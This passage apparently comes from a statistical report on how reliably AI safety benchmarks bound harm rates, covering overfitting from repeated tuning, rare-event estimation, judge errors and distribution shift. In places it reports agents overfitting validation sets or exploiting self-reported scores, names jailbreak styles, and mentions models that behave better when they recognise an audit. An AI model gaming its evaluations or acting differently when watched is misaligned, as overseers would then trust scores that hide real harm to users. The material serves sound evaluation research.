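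The validation sets behind these results had at most about 600 examples, far fewer than the test sets in the Kaggle study, which could explain why the two seem to conflict. Sampling error on 500 examples is 22 times as large as on the 249,344 in Kaggle's largest competition. If overfitting shrank at the same rate as sampling error, a gap of 2.2 points would fall to 0.1. It may shrink more slowly when the search is adaptive. On the income data, the winner's gap under Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that under random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. A safety benchmark with 1,000 prompts is much closer in size to these small validation sets than to the test sets in the large competitions.

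A search can be useful even if it inflates the score. Bayesian optimisation still found better models than random search did. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, the selected settings did worse on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried.

### Agents that tune against small benchmarks

Software agents can now carry out the whole loop of testing, diagnosing and revising, and they can overfit badly when data are scarce. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had the results of six models and received a validation error after every attempt, while the researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43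 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Of the final 4-point gap, 1.5 points existed before the search began because the seventh model was already harder to predict. The other 2.5 points appeared during the search. One hidden model is too few for a precise estimate, but the validation score became almost perfect while performance on new data did not improve, as we would expect from overfitting to six examples.

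*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model can build an AI agent for a business task, such as reviewing invoices or rebooking flights. The model can write its own internal benchmark and use it to improve the agent, which the researchers then score on an external set of new cases. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the internal score rose by 16.9 points on average and the external score by 3.2. In the only invoice-review build of the 13, the internal score rose by 54.9 points and the external score did not change.

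Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Across all models, the internal benchmarks had a median of 7.5 test cases. With that few cases, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. The 13 builds went through about two rounds of revision each, so each had about three versions. If the three versions were equally good and failed independently, the best score would be about 15 points higher than the first on average.

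However, versions of one agent tend to fail on the same cases, so chance probably explains less than this. The internal tests were also easier, since 65% of all builds scored nearly perfectly on them but much worse on the external ones. And a model that sees which of its own tests failed can fix exactly those cases. Srivastava and colleagues' figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that would require each builder to write a second batch of tests in the same way and leave it untouched until the end. The internal scores indicated the direction of a change better than its size. Both scores changed in 11 steps, and they moved in the same direction in ten of them.

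Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used tasks with automatic checks that the agents did not write, which rules out self-written tests as a cause of overfitting. They took 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and gave three optimisers 200 practice runs each to improve the same agent. One optimiser, GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions after reading records of its attempts, raised the pass rate on the 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that added ten new tasks, the optimised agent passed 54.5% and the original 56.8%.

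These percentages come from very few runs, because each agent attempted every task only twice. GEPA's agent passed 17 of 24 runs on the original tasks, and the agent it started from passed 15. On the larger set, GEPA's agent passed 24 of 44 and the starting agent passed 25. If those totals include the earlier runs, as the other figures suggest, GEPA's agent passed 7 of 20 runs on the new tasks and the starting agent passed 10. Chance could easily explain differences of two or three runs. The new tasks also came from a different group, with time limits of up to 30 minutes instead of 15, and the starting agent did worse on them too.

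The text of the instructions is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. GEPA expanded the instructions from 5 lines to 103 and included named lessons for individual tasks. Wang and colleagues found details of particular tasks in the text. Arora and Zhang count about one bit per character, so 98 extra lines of 50 characters would add about 4,900 bits. That would make the description-length bound vacuous even with 1,000 prompts. The second optimiser, Meta Harness, made a general repair to the agent's code, and its agent passed 68.2% on the larger set.

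The third optimiser, a product of the company where Wang and colleagues work, rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Its agent scored highest, at 72.7%. The ranking of the three optimisers is uncertain because there were so few runs, but the contrast between GEPA's long list of lessons and the general repairs fits the idea that short recipes carry over better.

### A safety classifier tuned on its benchmarks

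*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) provides a rare direct estimate of this overfitting for safety classifiers. Its classifier reads a language model's reply as it is generated and gives each token a probability that the reply is unsafe. It stops the reply if one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose these two thresholds by a grid search on the same six benchmarks (12,347 replies in total) that they used to report their results. They measured performance by the average F1 over the benchmarks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful replies caught.

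To estimate how much this choice had inflated the score, they randomly split each benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the classifier on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this for two random splits. The average F1 was 83.3 on the held-out halves, compared with 83.6 when they chose the thresholds and scored the classifier on the same data. The halves come from the same population and have the same kind of labels, so the 0.3-point difference is an estimate of selection noise alone.

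Such a small effect is plausible because tuning only two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting. A grid with steps of 0.025 has at most 1,681 pairs of thresholds, and the union bound over all of them is ±2.1 points for the plain error rate on 12,347 replies. Lenin and colleagues report that separate thresholds for each benchmark would have raised the F1 by about three points, but they rejected this option because there is no way to tell in deployment which benchmark a reply resembles.

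The estimate covers only the thresholds. Earlier in development, the team had collected the classifier's errors, including those on the six benchmarks, sorted them into types and generated 106,043 new training replies to correct them. Together with an averaging step, this raised the F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. The team removed copies and near-copies of benchmark replies from the new data, which prevents simple memorisation, but the benchmarks still determined which kinds of error the training addressed. Both halves of every benchmark were used in choosing those kinds of error, so splitting the benchmarks afterwards cannot reveal any overfitting the choice caused. To measure it, the team would have to repeat the error analysis and training using only one half, then score the result on the other.

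### When software agents run the trials

The evidence that repeated testing has caused little overfitting comes from people who tested models on large test sets with fixed labels. Kaggle's participants also saw only scores, and their final models were evaluated on a random private set. An evaluator can set up the same conditions for software agents, and a fresh final set protects against overfitting by agents as well as it does against overfitting by people. But the searches described above tuned against only six models, a handful of test cases or 12 tasks, so we can infer little about them from the Kaggle record.

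Agents also often receive more than a score. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a development loop that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop, and warns that this risks overfitting. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the report on failed cases listed the correct answers. The researchers removed the answers for the second experiment and kept a separate test set that only they could score.

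Safety benchmarks may also lack fixed labels. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, attributes the difference between the agents' validation and test results to the reuse of validation data and to agents exploiting scores they report themselves. More test examples reduce the first problem, but fixing the second requires a grader outside the agent's control.

Limited memory is the explanation least likely to carry over. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent keeps a file of the name, basic idea and results of every model it has tried, and it can consult this file before each new attempt. Such records don't fade with time, and if an operator deleted old entries, the agent's current code would still reflect them.

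Operators can impose a rule about clear improvements more reliably on software than on a research community. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method in which an agent learns only whether each change was accepted. The method divides the allowed failure probability among all possible sequences of decisions. This applies the tree argument, so the guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses its changes.

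The search determines whether agents' candidates are similar and have short descriptions. Versions of one agent may agree on most prompts, which an evaluator can check with prompt-by-prompt results. Description length is also easy to check. GEPA's instructions, for example, reached 195 lines after a second round of optimisation. If a developer's agent reads the failures on a 1,000-prompt safety benchmark and writes a lesson for each one, the developer cannot use Kaggle as evidence that the final score is sound.

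## What does a clean score say about rare harms after many trials?

An error of a few points hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a harm rate is nearer 5% or 20%, but some harms are serious at rates far below 1%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure in one reply per million would happen about 2,500 times a day. With 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's one-sided margin is 3.9 points, which is too wide to distinguish that rate from 3%. Reducing the margin to a hundredth of a point, or one in 10,000, would take about 150 million prompts.

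When harm is this rare, a model usually gives no harmful replies on a benchmark. The evaluator then needs an upper limit on the true rate of harmful replies given a clean score, and that limit depends on how many models were tested.

### Exact binomial limits and the rule of three

At low harm rates, exact binomial probabilities give a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, as in the earlier calculation for 50 checkpoints. The upper limit is the largest true rate p at which the test would have at least a δ chance of producing as few harmful replies as it did, or fewer. Clopper and Pearson introduced such intervals in 1934. For 50 harmful replies out of 1,000, the one-sided 95% limit is about 6.3%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.9%.

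For a clean score the calculation fits on one line:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is at most ln(1/δ)/n

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A two-sided 95% interval uses δ/2 instead of δ, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

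Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that machine learning researchers should report exact limits for every test set. If all 20 of 20 replies are harmless, the bell-curve interval has zero width, but the exact upper limit on the harm rate is 13.9%. With n clean prompts, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so 30,000 clean prompts are enough for a limit of one in 10,000.

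The limit is an upper bound on the harm rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reuse an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent for X-rays caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior belief centred on the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, their 95% limit is 0.11%. A developer could similarly argue from an earlier model's record, but a regulator would have to accept that the new model is likely to resemble the earlier one, which may be in dispute.

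### Fifty chances at a clean score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts and a model's true harm rate is 0.5%. The model's chance of a clean score, meaning no harmful replies, is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8.2%. If a developer tests 50 variants with this harm rate and they fail independently, the chance that at least one gets a clean score is 1 − (1 − 0.082)⁵⁰, or 98.6%, and on average four do.

For one frozen model, a clean score on 500 prompts gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the true harm rate. This limit doesn't hold if the developer tests 50 variants and picks a clean one. If all 50 have a true harm rate of 0.6%, each has about a 5% chance of a clean score, but the chance that at least one gets a clean score is about 92%.

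If the developer fixes the list of models in advance, the union bound corrects the limit by allowing each model a failure probability of 0.05/50, or 0.001. The limit becomes ln(50/0.05)/500, or about 1.4%. The same limit holds if the developer builds the variants one after another, learns only whether each is clean, and stops at the first clean one.

If the developer uses one bit of feedback from each trial to decide what to build next, 50 trials can lead to 2⁵⁰ different published models. The limit is then (50 · ln 2 + ln 20)/500, or about 7.5%.

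| How the developer used the prompts | Upper limit after 0 harmful replies to 500 prompts | Clean prompts needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen model | 0.6% | 30,000 |
| One of 50 models fixed in advance | 1.4% | 69,000 |
| 50 trials with one bit of feedback each | 7.5% | 377,000 |

Ordinary tuning could take a model's true harm rate about halfway to 7.5%. Suppose a harmless model refuses too much because it has 50 refusal rules, each blocking a different 0.2% of the prompt population, and that it would reply harmfully to every prompt a rule blocks. The team lifts one rule at a time and checks whether the benchmark stays clean. It stays clean if none of the 500 test prompts falls under the lifted rule, which has a probability of 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%. On average 18.4 rules look unnecessary, and the team removes them all. The final model still has a clean score, but its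 true harm rate is about 3.7%.

### What correlation between variants changes

The 98.6% figure applies when the variants fail on unrelated prompts. If they all failed on exactly the same prompts, either all of them or none would get a clean score, and the chance of finding a clean one would be 8.2%, the same as for a single model.

Partial overlap also makes a large difference. Suppose every variant fails on the same 0.4% of prompts, and each also fails on another 0.1% that no other variant fails on, for a total of 0.5%. A clean score is possible only if the test contains none of the shared prompts, which has probability 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or 13.5%. Then at least one of the 50 variants is almost sure to score clean, so the overall chance of a clean score is also about 13.5%.

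The union bound's limit of 1.4% holds however correlated the variants' failures are. To justify a lower limit, an evaluator would have to show that the failures overlap. The agreement rates used earlier for image classifiers do not help, because two models that each have a harm rate of 0.5% agree on at least 99% of prompts even if they never fail on the same one. The evaluator needs to compare the failures themselves, and clean variants have none on the test set. A larger development set might supply enough failures to compare.

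### Which harm rates can a benchmark certify?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean score should shift a reader's beliefs. The reader compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean score is more likely under the lower rate, and it shifts the odds towards that rate by a factor of

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ ≈ exp(np/2)

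For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the factor is 13.7 if p is 1% but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts are needed for several claims:

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with harm rate p is clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
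| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, that is too few for even a twofold shift when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for such harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur then compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. They have between 250 and 2,100 items, and seven are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would rarely get a clean score. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean score on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time and on AdvBench 59% of the time. No suite had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

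The audit uses only each suite's size and Kaur's assumed harm rates. It also includes suites that don't measure harm rates, such as XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test for excessive refusal. The audit can show that a suite is too small to support a claim, but not that a large enough suite is a good one.

These calculations assume one test of one model, and selection weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants that all have the same harm rate and fail independently, and reports only that one of them was clean. On AdvBench, the factor by which this result shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% falls from 13.7 to 4.1. On StrongREJECT, it falls from 4.8 to 1.1, because at least one clean variant was likely at either rate.

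Kaur sees more promise in tests that separate safe from unsafe models sharply. If an expert red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine, about the same effect as 4,400 clean prompts at p = 0.1%. But a developer who runs such a campaign against 50 unsafe variants has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that survives, if the outcomes are independent.

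### Are the trials independent?

All these limits assume that the n trials are independent, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption behind such bounds. Many benchmarks violate it because they include several prompts from the same template. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the limit after a clean score rises from 0.57% to 1.1%.

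Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation for binomial limits and recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the harm rate varies from template to template. In this example, that gives a limit of 0.8%. If all ten prompts from a template always had the same result, the limit would be 5.6%. The evaluator cannot tell from a clean score which limit is right, because without any failures they cannot see whether failures cluster. They have to estimate the correlation from other models or from a development set on which the model does fail.

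Adaptive red teaming raises a similar problem. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Counting the messages as a hundred trials would make the limit about thirty times too low.

### Many prompts or many replies to one prompt

A harm rate averages over both the choice of prompt and the randomness of the replies. Kaur gives an example from the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, for a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the developers had sampled five replies to each prompt. If one harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count, the harm rate per reply, which is the rate users face, could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 in 1,640.

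Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

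Grader errors could explain part of this. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once when each request gets 10,000 replies, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, a language model, makes mistakes. When harms are this rare, the grader's false alarms have to be rarer than the harm it is meant to detect.

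The probability of a harmful reply to one wording is also a poor predictor of the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates is subject to the winner's curse, but under ordinary sampling, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies much sooner.

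### Estimating rare outputs

Ordinary sampling needs millions of replies to measure a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less, sample replies y from this unsafe version u, and correct for the change:

estimate = average of h(y) · p(y)/u(y)

Here h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and u(y) are the reply's probabilities under the original and the unsafe model. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the unsafe model, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match ordinary sampling. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is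 too few to verify estimates much smaller than one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the model's weights to make the event more common. They checked their results mostly on events such as the appearance of a particular word, whose true probability they could estimate accurately by other means. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, one run in twenty was off by more than a factor of about 16.

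The main danger is that the estimate will be far too low. If a model can cause harm in two ways and the altered version makes only one common, the samples will hardly ever include the other. Yang and colleagues warn that their diagnostics can look good in this case because they calculate them from the same samples.

Liu and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged. It generates many partial replies in parallel, copies those whose internal activations suggest that harm is coming, and divides each one's statistical weight among its copies. The estimate is unbiased for any number of samples, but this is a weak assurance. An ordinary sample of 1,000 replies also gives an unbiased estimate of a one-in-a-million probability, and that estimate is zero 99.9% of the time. The method's guarantees about the size of the error hold only in the limit of many samples.

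*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt, without sampling error. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Any branches it misses could only increase the total.

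In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and harm was defined by a list of keywords. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search algorithm proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 in 10 million. About 70 ordinary replies, all harmless, gave a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 5.2%. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere between two limits that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A similar search for harmless replies could lower the upper limit, but lowering it to one in a million would require finding replies that together make up 99.9999% of the probability.

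### Whether these bounds survive selection

The lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues holds for any model, however the developer chose it, because it is a sum of known probabilities for that model and prompt. But it can only prove that a model is unsafe. If a developer computes the bound for 50 variants and publishes the variant with the lowest value, the bound is still correct, but it may be low because the search missed that variant's harmful replies.

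Estimates from importance sampling are subject to the winner's curse. A single estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the lowest of 50 may be far too low. An evaluator can largely remove this bias by freezing the chosen model and repeating the estimate with fresh random replies. This doesn't help if the method misses the same kind of harm every time, and a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its estimate may end up with one whose remaining harms are of that kind.

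Fresh prompts are harder to obtain than fresh replies. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining harm over inputs that a computer can generate without limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often a particular token becomes a model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Realistic harmful requests are much harder to generate this way.

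Angell and colleagues measure the probability of harm on some prompts, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the highest probability among new prompts. The predictions were accurate when the researchers randomly divided 7,725 rewritten requests into 30% for measurement and 70% for checking. But these were rewrites of only 309 requests, and a random division puts versions of nearly every request in both parts, so the test is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate for new requests.

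Suppose an evaluator samples 10,000 fresh replies to each of 500 prompts from a frozen model, and all five million are harmless. With 95% confidence, the average harm rate on those 500 prompts is below one in 1.6 million. For new prompts from the same population, the upper limit on the average harm rate is still 0.6%, because the model could be harmful every time on a small share of prompts that the test missed. If the developer had used those 500 prompts to choose the model from a fixed list of 50, the limit would be 1.4%.

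## Does the guarantee extend to prompts the benchmark did not sample?

Every bound so far applies to new prompts drawn from the same population as the test prompts. Users of a released model may send quite different prompts.

### Two errors in one score

Let Q be the benchmark's population of prompts and P the population of prompts that users send after release. R_Q(f) is the true risk from earlier sections, and R_P(f) is the deployment risk, the model's harm rate on P. The difference between the deployment risk and the benchmark score has two parts:

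R_P(f) − R̂(f) = [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R̂(f)]

Uniform convergence bounds the second bracket, which shrinks as the number of test prompts grows. The first bracket does not depend on the test prompts, so it stays the same however many the evaluator draws from Q.

In Kaur's extreme example, a model is harmful only on certain prompts, which almost never occur in Q but make up nearly all of P. Its true risk is then close to zero and its deployment risk close to 100%. A clean score therefore puts no limit on deployment risk unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two populations.

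One possible assumption is that a share w of user prompts is of kinds the benchmark leaves out entirely, while the rest follow Q. Then

R_P(f) ≤ (1 − w) · R_Q(f) + w

If 30,000 test prompts produce no failures, the benchmark risk R_Q is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. With w at 1%, the limit on deployment risk R_P is 1.01%, and testing a million more prompts without a failure would lower it only to 1.00%. The evaluator could instead assume that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the benchmark, so that R_P ≤ c · R_Q. With c = 20, the same test result limits deployment risk to one in 500. Estimating either w or c requires data about deployment.

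Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, so this gap is unsurprising. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle the question.

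Even a benchmark with the right kinds of request may contain them in the wrong proportions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of benchmark requests for hateful content and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a difference of about three times. But requests for sexual content were also 42 times as common in a collection of real conversations. By the proposed formula, that makes about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for hateful content and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own formula.)

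Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with predefined triggers. Only 72 document their blind spots, so an evaluator would have to guess w for most benchmarks.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

The bound on the second bracket requires the test prompts to be independent draws from Q. Most benchmark developers write prompts by hand or with a language model and keep the ones they like, so it is unclear what population a "new prompt of the same kind" would come from. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes an automated process for writing new prompts for an existing safety benchmark. The new prompts were harder on average than the originals, and scores fell most for the models that complied most readily. Different processes produced the two sets, so a score on one may not hold for the other.

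An evaluator can introduce random sampling deliberately. If a team writes 5,000 prompts and a computer picks 1,000 of them at random for the final test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the score and the average over all 5,000. Hoeffding showed that the inequality also holds for draws without replacement. The guarantee is then valid, but it covers only those 5,000 prompts.

### Families of near-copies

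If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 families of ten near-copies, and results in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, the previous section's correction for similar prompts makes them equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 180, independent prompts. At a measured harm rate of 5%, the bell-curve margin grows from ±1.4 to ±3.2 percentage points. Adding more phrasings to each family hardly helps, because 100 families with this correlation can't provide more information than 200 independent prompts.

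This correction describes the variance of the score, so an evaluator cannot put 180 into Hoeffding's inequality. A rigorous bound counts each family as one observation. For the best of 50 models fixed in advance, this gives a margin of ±19.5 points, compared with ±6.2 on 1,000 independent prompts.

Researchers have measured such correlations in real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It collected 8,830 replies by giving only 350 prompts to several models under different conditions. The correlation between replies to the same prompt was 0.17, so the replies provided as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the reported error margins should have been 2.3 times as wide. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying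 rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so its thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined. However, it measured similarity in the prompts' text, whereas the effective sample size depends on whether models get similar results on those prompts. Large effects can also remain after correcting for dependence between prompts. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging the results within groups of related prompts changed its main effect only from 0.82 to 0.80.

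### Errors of the automated judge

On most safety benchmarks, another language model judges whether each reply is harmful. The bounds then apply to the rate at which the judge flags replies. If the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share u of harmless ones, a model with an actual harm rate h has an expected score of

flagged rate = s · h + u · (1 − h)

More test prompts give a more precise estimate of the flagged rate but do not bring that rate closer to h. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. In the table, the shares of harmless replies that were flagged follow from the paper's published figures, and the last column assumes the same error rates apply to a new model.

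| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Expected score if the actual harm rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

An evaluator who knows s and u can solve the equation for h, but this divides the sampling error by s − u. With 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's margin of ±4.3 points becomes ±5.3 for the HarmBench classifier and about ±80 for Qwen2.5-3B.

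The correction also requires s and u to be the same for the published model as for the replies that people labelled. Selection makes this less likely, because a developer who keeps the candidates with the fewest flagged replies will tend to favour models whose harmful replies the judge misses. The uniform bound on the flagged rate holds either way, so it cannot reveal this problem.

Asking the same judge again does little to reduce its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one answer carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. A judge's false alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

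Judges may also apply different definitions of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, and graded every reply with each benchmark's scorer. For the same replies to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average unsafe rate was 97% with its own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe. With the other four scorers it was about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%, the lowest coming from a scorer that requires specific harmful details.

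Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive because their sample is small.

### Attackers who choose prompts after release

A uniform convergence guarantee still holds when a developer chooses the model after seeing the test prompts, but it doesn't cover prompts that attackers choose after seeing the model. Suppose a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000. An attacker who tries 30,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If the attacker posts it online and thousands of others use it, the deployment population comes to depend on the model's weaknesses.

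A bound can cover attacks that the evaluator lists in advance. Suppose the list has 50 templates for disguising a harmful request, and the evaluator applies all of them to the same 1,000 randomly drawn requests. The union bound then gives a margin of ±6.2 points for the success rates of all 50 templates at once, including whichever one attackers prefer. The bound does not cover an attack invented after release. Kaur mentions published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play.

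The tested system must also be the one people use. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores do not apply to a product that uses either model without the filter.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will have a lower risk on Q than on P, however large the test is. To guard against this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected trained models that showed more signs of recognising an audit than the original model (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). This check would miss a model that recognised the test without showing it. Two untrained open models showed almost no signs of recognising an audit.

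### Optimised, held-out and audit evaluations

The main experiments of Chen and colleagues test whether gains on some benchmarks carry over to others. They gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of finding training methods that reduce ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model is processing). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received its scores. The study used three kinds of evaluation:

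- The agents optimised scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples.
- A held-out benchmark tested the same failure in a different domain, scenario or format. The agents never saw its scores, but the researchers used them to choose one of the leading methods for further testing.
- The final audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody used these audits to choose a method in the main experiments.

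For each optimised benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement, or headroom, that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark does not improve.

For all ten failures, the top method on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audits also found less of the targeted behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers chose failures that already had benchmarks, and models with clear room for improvement, so the ten failures were not a random sample of all alignment failures. If they had been, ten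 successes would imply with 95% confidence that the approach works for at least 74% of all alignment failures.

They also checked whether the methods damaged the models' general abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failed methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed this check because, with 200 prompts, it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

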